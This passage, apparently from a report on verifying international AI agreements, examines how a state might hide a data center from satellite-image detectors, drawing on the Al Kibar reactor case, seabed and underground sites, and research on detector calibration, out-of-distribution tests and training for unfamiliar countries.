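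A monitor could reduce the uncertainty by running known programs on Ascends or TPUs and adding the recordings to the training data. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that a varied set of chips helps a great deal. The monitor would first need to know which chips to expect at the site and obtain them.

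## Sites built or placed to avoid recognition

The buildings and chips described so far would mislead a monitor by accident. A state that meant to break an agreement could instead choose a design or location because detectors handle it badly. The argument that it would get away with this has four premises:

1. A detector relies on certain signatures, such as cooling equipment and substations.
2. The state can learn or guess which ones.
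3. It can remove or hide them at a bearable cost.
4. The altered site leaves no other trace that anyone is watching.

The first two are probably true of any detector a monitor could build today. The other two are much weaker, at least for large sites, because a disguised data center still needs chips, power and cooling.

### Learning what a detector looks for

A trained image detector may use visible features that even its developers haven't identified, such as the spacing between halls. A site might therefore still get a high score after a state has hidden its chillers and substation, and the state might not know why.

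Anyone trying to hide a data center would know where to start, because people who track data centers publish much of what they look for. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain how to analyse the images, but the Federation's own guide to visible features partly does. A monitor could keep its model secret, but it would probably have trained the model on many of the same well-known sites. By Kay's account, Iraq had less information than this when it buried the power line to Tarmiya.

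### Why average accuracy understates the risk

Suppose a developer tests a detector on known data centers and gets these results:

| Design | Share of known data centers | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and substation both visible | 80% | 98% |
| Only one of them visible | 15% | 80% |
| Neither visible | 5% | 20% |

The average recall of about 91% weights each design by how common it is, but a state trying to hide a site doesn't choose a design at random. If it picks the last design, the detector has a 20% chance of finding the site. If it knows only to avoid the standard design and chooses between the other two by coin toss, the chance is 50%.

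Average recall is Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of data centers with design i and rᵢ is the model's recall on that design. A builder trying to evade detection can choose the design with the lowest rᵢ among those it can afford. Testing on more ordinary data centers makes the estimate of average recall more precise but does not change that minimum.

The minimum is also the hardest figure to measure. A test on 100 data centers would include only five of the rarest design in the table. If the detector found one of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on that design would run from under 1% to about 72%.

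The losses measured across climates, countries and sensors have the same limitation because nobody chose those conditions to defeat the model. A state can also combine difficult conditions, for example by hiding equipment at a small site in a country with few catalogued data centers. Tests that change one condition at a time don't measure how well a model would perform on the combination. The state might also try to manipulate how the site appears to a model rather than to a person, which is another reason not to rely on average accuracy.

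### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria's secret nuclear reactor at Al Kibar is a well-documented example of a building disguised against overhead observation. Construction near the Euphrates began in about 2001, and Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007, when the reactor was nearly finished but had never run. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials explained how they had identified the reactor.

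US intelligence officials had known for years that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrians, but they did not know where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in Syria's Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched images of the area and found a large, unidentified building that already looked complete from outside. The images showed no sign of the massive electrical supply, ventilation and cooling systems that an analyst would expect at a reactor.

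The Syrian reactor closely resembled the design of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which at the time had a tall stack for venting gas and a separate cooling tower. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008), the lack of a similar stack and tower at the Syrian site had puzzled outside observers. The Syrians had built the reactor in a canyon and added thin walls and a light roof that changed the building's outline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries declare their nuclear activities, later established that a considerable part of the building was below ground and that the high-voltage equipment was buried (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2011). The reactor needed no cooling tower because pipes would carry water from the river and back.

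In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building over a period of time. Some showed the top of the reactor vessel, with a pattern of tubes like the one at Yongbyon. Others showed the building's outer shape before the false walls went up. Analysts established that the reactor was inside that building by matching the windows, doors and other openings in the photographs to satellite images. The officials also cited North Korean purchases of equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002 and a cargo shipment in 2006.

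In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, argued that the agency would soon have identified the reactor without the photographs. He said that analysts had already marked the building as suspicious, and that the cooling pipes laid to the river in spring 2007 would have left little doubt. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the site, replied that he was "inherently suspicious" of such accounts. Hayden may well be right, but the pipes appeared some six years into the project. By early August the pipeline and pump house looked finished, and the officials judged that the reactor could have started at any time after that. On Hayden's account, images alone would have identified the reactor only a few months before it could have begun operating.

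Independent analysts had an easier task after the bombing. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, found the building by searching commercial images along the Euphrates, and suggested that a pump station on the river might supply its cooling water. Even then, experts disagreed about what the building was. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, the sceptics included the head of the IAEA at the time.

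The IAEA visited in June 2008, after Syria had demolished and buried the building's remains. Its inspectors found uranium particles and river pumps powerful enough to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps served a water-treatment plant, but no pipe had connected them to it before the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Excavation has since uncovered more of the cooling system, and in September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was consistent with a reactor (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

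A detector trained on the usual external features of reactors would probably have given Al Kibar a low score. Analysts noticed it because they were already searching that region, and because a large building in a remote canyon had no obvious purpose. A data center on an industrial estate wouldn't stand out in the same way.

The Americans' only high-quality satellite images of the building were taken after the false walls were in place. Satellites now photograph most places far more often, so a monitor would have a better chance of seeing a building before its owner disguised it.

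A large data center would also have more heat to hide than the reactor at Al Kibar. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about 17,000 H100s would release as much heat as the 25-megawatt reactor, and 100,000 would release six times as much. The reactor never ran, so there is no evidence of whether warm water in the river would have exposed it.

### Data centers on the seabed

Some people who work on AI agreements have suggested that a state could hide a data center under the sea, in sealed containers connected to the shore by cable. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examine whether a state could secretly train a large model this way with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Undersea cables could supply this, since they already carry far more power, and seawater would cool the equipment.

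All of that power ends up as heat, but the study finds that the heat would rarely be detectable at the surface. In most open coastal water, currents would dilute it until the surface warmed by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant is much larger and releases its water at one point on the surface. A data center in calm water, such as a lake, would be easier to detect because it would warm the surface by an estimated 0.7 to 2.4 °C. These calculations are rough, because nobody has built an underwater data center anywhere near this size.

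Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of an underwater data center's transformers from 5 to 20 km away, so a monitor would usually have to place them in the suspected country's territorial waters. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so the monitor would still need to survey the seabed with sonar to identify the source.

Building the site would be much harder to hide. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Only a few dozen shipyards could make the containers. A monitor can track the ships through the position signals that commercial vessels broadcast, and use radar satellites to spot any that have switched the signals off. This monitoring would fail if the state had finished the work before the agreement began or made it look like an ordinary commercial project.

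Repairs would create further traffic. Teague and colleagues point to a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have about one every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the fault by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but the operator of an undersea site would have to raise a container or install a lot of spare equipment in advance.

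The low failure rate in Microsoft's underwater experiment, Project Natick, may not apply to large AI training runs. Fewer than 1% of its 864 servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but none contained the kind of AI chips used for large training runs. The study also argues that the sealed atmosphere that protected the servers wouldn't prevent faults in the optical connections between chips, which are arguably the worst reliability problem in such runs.

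### Underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground data center, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, is a more likely way to evade an agreement than one on the seabed. Technicians can reach the equipment, and deliveries and staff attract little attention at a factory. They accept that a site on land may be easier to find once it is running, but think this matters less than the difficulty of hiding construction at sea. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, because they calculated heat and sound only for the seabed.

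An underground site hides the features that image detectors depend on most, such as large halls and rooftop equipment. Its builders still have to remove rock, and the finished site needs entrances, power and somewhere to release its heat. Companies are already putting data centers underground for commercial reasons, according to Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025), so the engineering is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that specialized sensors could help with underground sites, but they describe this kind of intelligence as a way to confirm suspicions rather than search for sites.

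A disguised industrial building remains visible but lacks the features that would distinguish it from its neighbours. Sources disagree about how easy this is to achieve. Epoch AI considers the massive chillers of a large data center hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could fairly easily hide the difference between the cooling of an AI data center and that of an ordinary one. Both views could be correct, because Scher and Thiergart have much smaller sites in mind, with about 5,000 chips and 6 megawatts each.

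Nobody knows how well a detector would do at that size. Clymer's test included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

### What disguise costs

Money is probably a government's smallest obstacle to hiding a data center. AI chips usually cost far more than the building around them, so a specially designed building would add little to the total. A state could also divide a training run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers and argue that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more. They assume the 30% for the sake of argument, but there is no obvious reason to think the real figure would be many times higher.

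Another drawback of dividing the run is that the monitor has to find only one of the 20 sites to expose the violation. If it had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the same disguise might fool the detector at all 20. But once the monitor found one site, it would know what to look for, as when a known Amazon site in Indiana helped Epoch AI confirm another in Mississippi.

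A state that wants to keep up with the leading AI developers falls behind while it digs tunnels or lays cable, because computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 40% a year. A site that opens two years late with the chips its owner originally planned for will do about half as much computing as a new site with the same power supply.

But a state that wants only a certain level of capability may benefit from waiting. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years. The smaller site would be easier to disguise, so a fixed limit on computing power would become harder to enforce over time.

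The premise that disguise is practical is therefore weak for a large site needed soon, but much stronger for small sites on land, provided the state can wait or can make the small sites work together.

### Traces that remain

Disguising a data center does not hide the purchase of its chips. Dividing a site hides its buildings and power use, but twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each need as many chips as one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. They note that fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is based on a similar assumption, that even a classified government project will probably have obtained its chips through traceable channels at some point.

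Tracking works less well for chips sold before record-keeping began, or made in a country that controls both the factory and the records. In those cases, suppliers of other data center components may help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that an underwater or otherwise hidden data center would be hard to find with satellite images and open sources if its owner kept it secret well. It adds that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, and that documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site.

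Transmission lines are a good clue to large data centers. Public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers it unlikely that any large data center currently runs on buried lines. This is somewhat reassuring about existing sites, but commercial operators have little reason to hide their lines, whereas Iraq and Syria did have a reason and buried theirs.

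Electricity records could also expose a data center in a building that looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that getting these records requires the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a data center is unlikely to allow. They also find that an outside observer could not identify a small site by its power signature. A 6-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and many factories use more.

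Al Kibar shows how much evidence other than the building itself can matter. The Syrians hid the reactor well from above, but they couldn't build it without foreign specialists, imported equipment and people who might take photographs. Lewis wonders whether a Syrian review of the failure might conclude that North Korea's involvement gave the project away, and that Syria could have obtained the same help less conspicuously. A state with its own chip industry and engineers would have fewer foreign contacts who could expose a hidden data center.

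Such cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders can study only the secret sites that someone eventually found. Other parts of Syria's programme stayed hidden from inspectors for much longer. When reporters asked in 2008 where the uranium for the reactor would come from, the American officials had nothing they could share. In 2011 the IAEA could not assess three other sites allegedly connected to Al Kibar. It did not establish until 2026, after a change of government in Syria, that the country had also failed to declare a fuel plant and a store. Zappei reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods.

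At least one intelligence service knew about hidden material before the inspectors did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israel had been closely watching a site where the old government stored material from the reactor project, and very few people in the United States, Israel or Syria knew about it. Syria's new government notified the IAEA of its discovery in a letter of 17 July 2026 (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In its 2011 report, the agency regretted that nobody had told it about the reactor itself, at Al Kibar, in time for inspectors to see the building before Israel destroyed it.

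## Whether a model can signal that an image is unfamiliar

A detector that did badly in a new country would be less of a problem if it flagged doubtful images, because analysts could check those themselves and leave the rest to the model. The flags could be based on the model's own confidence or on a separate test of how much an image differs from the training data. Both methods can work for some kinds of change, but neither is likely to flag a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

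### Calibration, abstention and out-of-distribution detection

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If a building's data center score is 0.1, the model is 90% confident that the building is something else. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the test images into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

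ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. For example, a test with 100 images might give these results:

| Average confidence | Images | Correct answers | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.07, and the model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy wherever the two differ.

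A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 large buildings are data centers and a model is 99.9% confident that every one of the 100,000 is something else. Its ECE is below 0.001, but it misses all 20 data centers.

Abstention, also called selective prediction, sends a model's least certain predictions to people for review and accepts the rest. In a search for data centers, the most important cases are buildings that score somewhat below the detection threshold. An analyst might check a building that scores 0.3 but not one that scores 0.01, so abstention recovers a missed data center only if the model gave it an uncertain score.

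Out-of-distribution detection measures how unlike the training data an image is, whatever answer the model gives. Some methods use the model's final scores, and others use its features, the numbers its inner layers calculate from the image. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

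### The Air Force's missile detector

A well-known example of misplaced confidence comes from a US Air Force test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described the test in 2021, according to Military Times. The program did well at first, when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident.

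If both figures are averages over the same answers, the ECE was at least 0.65. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The test is old and provides little evidence about how accurate current detectors are. It changed both the number of missiles and the angle, so it can't show how much each mattered. But more recent research has found the same pattern in much newer models.

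### Confidence under simulated cloud and noise

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 encoders on nine datasets. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into features, and users train a smaller model on those features for their own task. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs. The last, a simple baseline, used random filters.

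The team trained the smaller models on clean images, then tested them on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity. Four of the datasets require one label for each image, such as "forest" or "river". These are the average results for those four:

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
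| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

On clean images, the two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. On degraded images, the satellite-trained encoders had the higher average expected calibration error (ECE) for every type of damage at every level, and nearly all the error was overconfidence. The other five datasets, which require a label for each pixel, showed a similar difference under blur and noise.

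A monitor might expect the opposite, since satellite-trained encoders seem the natural choice for satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these encoders' features may be too stable. When cloud or noise damaged an image, the features changed less than those of general encoders, although they lost just as much useful information. A classifier that receives nearly the same features for a damaged image will give nearly the same confidence.

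The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all by one measure. The encoders in the two groups also differ in size, design and training methods, so the choice of training images may not be the only cause.

The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images also had almost no relation to their ranking under level 3 cloud, so a clean test was a poor guide to which encoder to choose. This makes calibration hard to check in advance, and developers rarely report it. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite images and found none that gave a calibration measure for its model's predictions.

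They also tried three ways to improve calibration:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which the developer chooses using clean images. It left the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders under level 3 cloud at 0.40.
- **An ensemble** averages the answers of several models, in this case five. It helped somewhat under level 3 cloud but left large errors, and for six encoders it made calibration slightly worse under the heaviest cloud.
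- **A Gaussian process**, a statistical model with uncertainty built in, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud. It also tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Letting the models abstain on the images they were least confident about also failed. At level 5, where cloud covered almost the whole image, the models were right only 15% of the time. Leaving out the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy less as the cloud thickened, until the gain was almost zero. With 85 errors in every 100 images, if the 10 images left out are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, having people check them corrects only 8 or 9 errors and leaves about 76.

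Heavy cloud is manageable because a monitor can usually wait for clear images. The model's confidence is more worrying, because it stayed high when the images no longer contained enough information for a good answer.

The study did not test a change of country or satellite, and the team did not retrain the encoders. The experiments described earlier show that accuracy often falls in a new region. This study's results don't show how much confidence would fall too, but they do show that a monitor shouldn't assume it will.

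### Tests that look for unfamiliar images

Since confidence can fail in this way, researchers have built separate tests that compare new images with the training data. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, designed one for satellite images, called TARDIS. It works in four steps:

1. Collect some of the model's training images and some unlabelled images from the places where the model will be used.
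2. Run the model on both sets and record its features.
3. Sort all the images into clusters with similar features. If training images make up too small a share of a cluster, label the new images in it as unfamiliar.
4. Train a simple classifier on those labels. It then gives any later image a probability of being unfamiliar.

The team tried TARDIS on 17 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. In ten of them, they trained a model on nine types of land use and treated the tenth as unfamiliar. The results varied widely:

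| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Floods in Nepal | Floods in the American Midwest | 1.00 |
| Nine other types of land use | Seas and lakes | 1.00 |
| Nine other types of land use | Industrial areas | 0.96 |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 |
| Nine other types of land use | Residential areas | 0.82 |
| Nine other types of land use | Highways | 0.56 |

The result for industrial areas is encouraging because it shows that such a test can pick out a type of site missing from the training data. But the other nine types were mostly farmland, vegetation and water. For data centers, the test would have to distinguish them from warehouses and factories, which look much more like them.

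Highways went almost undetected, possibly because a highway in these coarse images is a thin line through fields or houses, and the model had been trained on many images of both. When Ekim and colleagues gave the classifier the correct labels instead of labels from clustering, its AUROC rose only to 0.63, so the model's features evidently contained little that distinguished highways.

TARDIS takes little computing power to run on a large scale. The team estimates that it could screen all of mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. When they applied it to a model that outlines farm fields, using images from around the world, it tended to flag deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar. But the model may still be right about an unfamiliar image, as a field detector probably is when it finds no fields in the Sahara.

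*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a comparison by Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026), separates tests on single images from tests on batches. They trained models to recognise types of scene in one collection of aerial images, then switched to other collections. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% after a switch.

For that model and switch, six methods that examine one image at a time had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group of images correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. An operator would have to either send most familiar images to analysts or leave most unfamiliar ones unflagged.

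Three of the six methods had done much better in the TARDIS study, with average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 for changes in place, time or type of disaster. A method's good result on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

The batch methods compare the features of 16, 32 or 64 new images with those of a reference set and test whether the two distributions differ. Almansour and Tonguz found that the methods generally detected a larger share of the shifted batches as batch size increased. In the same switch of collections, the Cramér–von Mises test was reliable with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance needed more. These detection rates include only batches that had shifted, so they don't measure how often the tests raise false alarms.

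Averaging explains most of the advantage of testing a group of images rather than one. Suppose images from a new country score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations higher than familiar images on some measure of unfamiliarity, and the scores follow a bell curve. A test on one image then has an AUROC of about 0.71. The average of 16 independent images has a standard deviation a quarter as large, so the same difference equals 3.2 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to about 0.99.

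The comparison focuses mainly on drones, for which speed matters more than it does for a treaty monitor. The single-image methods took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, so even the slowest could check 100,000 buildings in about six minutes. Batch methods also take time to collect images, but a satellite search produces thousands at once.

Batch tests can show a monitor that a country as a whole looks different from the training data, but not which building to visit. If one data center in a batch of 64 looked odd and the other 63 buildings were ordinary warehouses, the batch average would barely move.

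### Data centers that look familiar

Snow changes the colour and texture of an entire scene, so the features of a snowy image may be far from anything in the training data. A data center in a plain shed may have almost the same features as the warehouses that the developer used as negative examples. Combining a detector with a test for unfamiliarity would then give these results:

| Building | Data center score | Unfamiliarity | What happens |
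|---|---|---|---|
| Typical data center | High | Low | An analyst checks it |
| Ordinary warehouse | Low | Low | Nobody checks it |
| Data center under snow | Low | High | An analyst checks it |
| Data center that looks like a warehouse | Low | Low | Nobody checks it |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used everyday photographs to demonstrate the problem. They trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A standard method based on the model's features had an AUROC of 0.537 at recognising the dogs as new. The model only had to learn what separates a cat from a vehicle, and a dog shares most of those features with a cat.

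A data center detector can make the same mistake. If chillers and generators are enough to separate data centers from warehouses in training, the model doesn't need to learn subtler differences. It will then mistake a data center without visible chillers or generators for a warehouse, even if a careful analyst could have spotted another clue.

Better features would help in that case, but slowly. Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the largest model they tested had an error of more than 5% that no method using its features could remove.

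One common remedy is to train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. But the models agree more as the training data grows, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign. Another is to add a class for "anything else", but this mainly helps with objects similar to the examples in that class. In one test where those examples were cups and skyscrapers, the model recognised bottles and cans as new but failed on hamsters and mice.

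In one experiment, training a model to be unsure about unusual images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10%. A detector trained this way might miss snow-covered data centers that it would otherwise have recognised.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) fault existing methods for recognising a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features. Such methods could miss a warehouse-like data center, because it has all the familiar features of a warehouse. The COSTARR method also uses information that the model normally discards. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tries to measure the part of an image that familiar features don't explain. Either approach might catch a disguised building with one odd detail, such as an unusual vent.

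If a building shows nothing unusual, no test on its image can flag it as unfamiliar. The image is in distribution because the training data contain many just like it, so even a perfect test would correctly classify it as familiar.

Detectors that draw boxes have a further weakness, because the usual tests for unfamiliarity score only objects that the detector has already boxed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with everyday photographs of objects missing from the training data. One detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one test set, so the tests had nothing to score in those images.

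Objects that resembled a known class were more likely to get a box, but the detectors also mistook them for that class more often. On average, the methods identified about 14% of the similar objects as unknown, and between 3% and 9% of the most different ones. A classifier that scores every tile avoids the missing boxes, but it can still mistake a data center for a warehouse.

### Looking for unusual surroundings

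A building can look ordinary but be in an unusual setting. A shed with a power supply large enough for a steelworks warrants closer inspection, regardless of how its roof looks. The American analysts who noticed Al Kibar reasoned similarly.

The closest test of this idea is *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for deciding when a person should review a model's map of a burn scar, flood or landslide. The system combines facts about the location, such as elevation and land cover, with the distance between the image's features and the training data, and with the disagreement among several models. It makes the decision with a small decision tree, so an analyst can see why it referred an image for review.

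The table shows how often the maps failed a minimum standard of accuracy, first for all test images and then for the half that each method trusted most:

| Task | All images | Trusted half, best single signal | Trusted half, combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Floods | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Landslides | 53% | 41% | 43% |

Combining the signals clearly helped with burn scars but made little difference in the other two tasks. Abstention was more useful here than under Lehmann and colleagues' simulated cloud, because the failure rate in the trusted half was lower in all three tasks.

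Adding facts about the location gave mixed results. For floods, the system used the number of training images from nearby places in all 30 runs. For burn scars, it predicted failures better without the location data. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suspect that extra facts can add noise when there are few examples to learn from. A data center monitor would have even fewer examples, because the decision tree learns from cases in which the model is known to have failed, and nobody has a list of the secret data centers a model has missed.

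A simple rule about power would avoid that problem. A monitor could estimate how much electricity each building should need for its apparent type and size, then list the buildings whose supply far exceeds the estimate. In the first section's example, an analyst who checked 1,000 unflagged buildings at random had about a 2% chance of finding either of the two missed data centers. If both were among the 1,000 buildings with the most excess power, checking those instead would cover both. The analyst might still need an inspection to learn what a building contained.

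This only partly answers the objection about familiar-looking sites. The image model still gives no warning, and the power rule is a second detector that relies on a different signature. The rule needs power data that the owner can't easily falsify, and it fails if the owner has buried the cables, as Iraq and Syria did.

The rule should work best for a large data center disguised as a storage warehouse, because a warehouse has little use for 100 megawatts. It would be much weaker against a 6-megawatt site disguised as a factory, because many real factories use more power than that. To find such a site, the monitor would have to check whether the factory's output justifies its electricity use, which requires trade records or an inspection.

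## Training and testing models for countries they have not seen

Most methods for preparing a detector for a new country need data from that country, such as unlabelled images or a few labelled examples. A monitor can photograph any country, but it hardly ever has a confirmed hidden data center to use as a labelled example. It therefore has to use methods that researchers developed for easier problems and test whether they work.

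### More varied training data

The simplest remedy is to train on images from more places. A model trained on many building styles is less likely to rely on a local feature such as open-air substations. In the RWDS climate tests, adding a second training zone usually reduced the losses, but it also added more images, which may explain part of the improvement. Research on schools and solar panels shows that the benefit depends on which images the developer adds and which images those replace.

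Maduako, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated School Location Mapping at Scale from Satellite Imagery*, trained classifiers to find schools for UNICEF and ran them in eight countries. They built six national models, two regional models that pooled neighbouring African countries, and a global model that pooled everything. These were the F1 scores:

| Model | Training images | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
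| Six national models | 6,411 to 15,394 each | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| West Africa | 23,589 | 0.91 |
| East Africa | 18,611 | 0.92 |
| Global | 62,721 | 0.85 |

Maduako and colleagues conclude that regional models beat both the national models and the global one. The scores clearly support the claim about the global model. They give weaker support to the claim about the national models, because the team scored each model on its own validation images, and Rwanda's national model (0.94) scored higher than the East African one. On average, the regional models scored only about 0.01 higher than the national models they combine. A direct comparison in Kenya provides better evidence, since the regional model flagged fewer places than the Kenyan model but found more schools that were missing from the map. The team did not have time to check the global model's results there.

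The global model did worse than the national models, even though it was trained on all of their images. The team attributes this to schools differing too much between regions for a data set from so few countries to capture. Concept shift could also contribute, since an L-shaped building beside an empty field may be a school in one country and something else in another.

The team also searched Ghana and Uzbekistan, which supplied no training images. The paper lists the share of known schools found there as 17% and 29%, against 43% to 79% in the other six countries. Two flaws weaken this comparison as evidence that the models do worse in unfamiliar countries. In most of the other six, the known schools were largely the ones the models had trained on. Some of the percentages also don't match the paper's counts. Niger has the highest listed share, 79%, but the counts show that the model rediscovered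 only 151 of 1,060 known schools, or 14%. Applying the same calculation everywhere gives a range of 14% to 67% for the six countries, and Ghana (17%) and Uzbekistan (25%) fall within it.

In the school study, the number of images grew with the number of countries. Ranalli, Zech and Tetens (2024) kept the number of images fixed in *Diversifying training data does not improve generalizability of neural network models*. They had six sets of labelled aerial images of solar panels: two from California, two from France, and one each from northern Germany and New York. They trained a model on every possible mix of the six, always with 800 images for training and tuning, and scored each model on how well the areas it marked overlapped the real panels (IoU).

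Models trained and tested on the same source had an average IoU of 0.71. On a source left out of training, models trained on more varied mixes of sources scored higher on average, but even those trained on the most varied mixes reached only about 60% of the score of a locally trained model. Results for particular mixes were also hard to predict, with models trained on two outside sources reaching from 4% to 82% of the local score.

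When the training data already included the test source, adding other sources lowered the overall score. Ranalli and colleagues suspect this is because each added source displaced some local images. Most of the loss was in recall, which fell by as much as 40%, while precision sometimes rose slightly. A monitor would rather lose precision than recall, since misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

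Some of the losses had little to do with geography. The two French sets come from different image providers, one at 10 centimetres per pixel and the other at 20. A model trained on the coarser set marked only 36% of the panel area in the sharper one, although 95% of what it marked was correct. The frames around individual panels are visible only in sharp images, and some models trained on coarser images apparently mistook them for gaps between panels.

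### When variety helps

Several of these results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Varied training data usually helps in a place with no local training data, as it did on average for solar panels and in most of the RWDS tests. But a model trained on varied data may not match one trained on local data. Variety can also make a model worse when the developer has a fixed number of images and replaces local ones with foreign ones.

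That doesn't explain the global school model, which was trained with foreign images added and no local ones removed. The relevance of the foreign images may be the missing factor, since schools in neighbouring countries are probably more alike than schools on different continents.

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tested the relevance of training data more directly. They generated 5,453 artificial aerial images of known scene types and used them to look for weaknesses in nine vehicle detectors. All nine did poorly in urban scenes and seven in industrial ones. They then added roughly 2,000 real images of each weak scene type to the training data. Average precision rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 percentage points.

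The team also added the same number of randomly chosen images to one of the original training sets, which lowered the scores of two of the three detectors in most scene types. This evidence is limited because the team measured the gains on its artificial images, and one of the two random sets consisted of everyday photographs instead of aerial ones. It still suggests that a developer should find out where a detector is weak before collecting more data.

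For a data center detector, this favours adding foreign sites to the local examples instead of replacing them, starting with countries that have similar climates and building methods. Neither study tested data centers, so the developer would still have to measure whether each addition improved recall.

### Adapting with unlabelled local images

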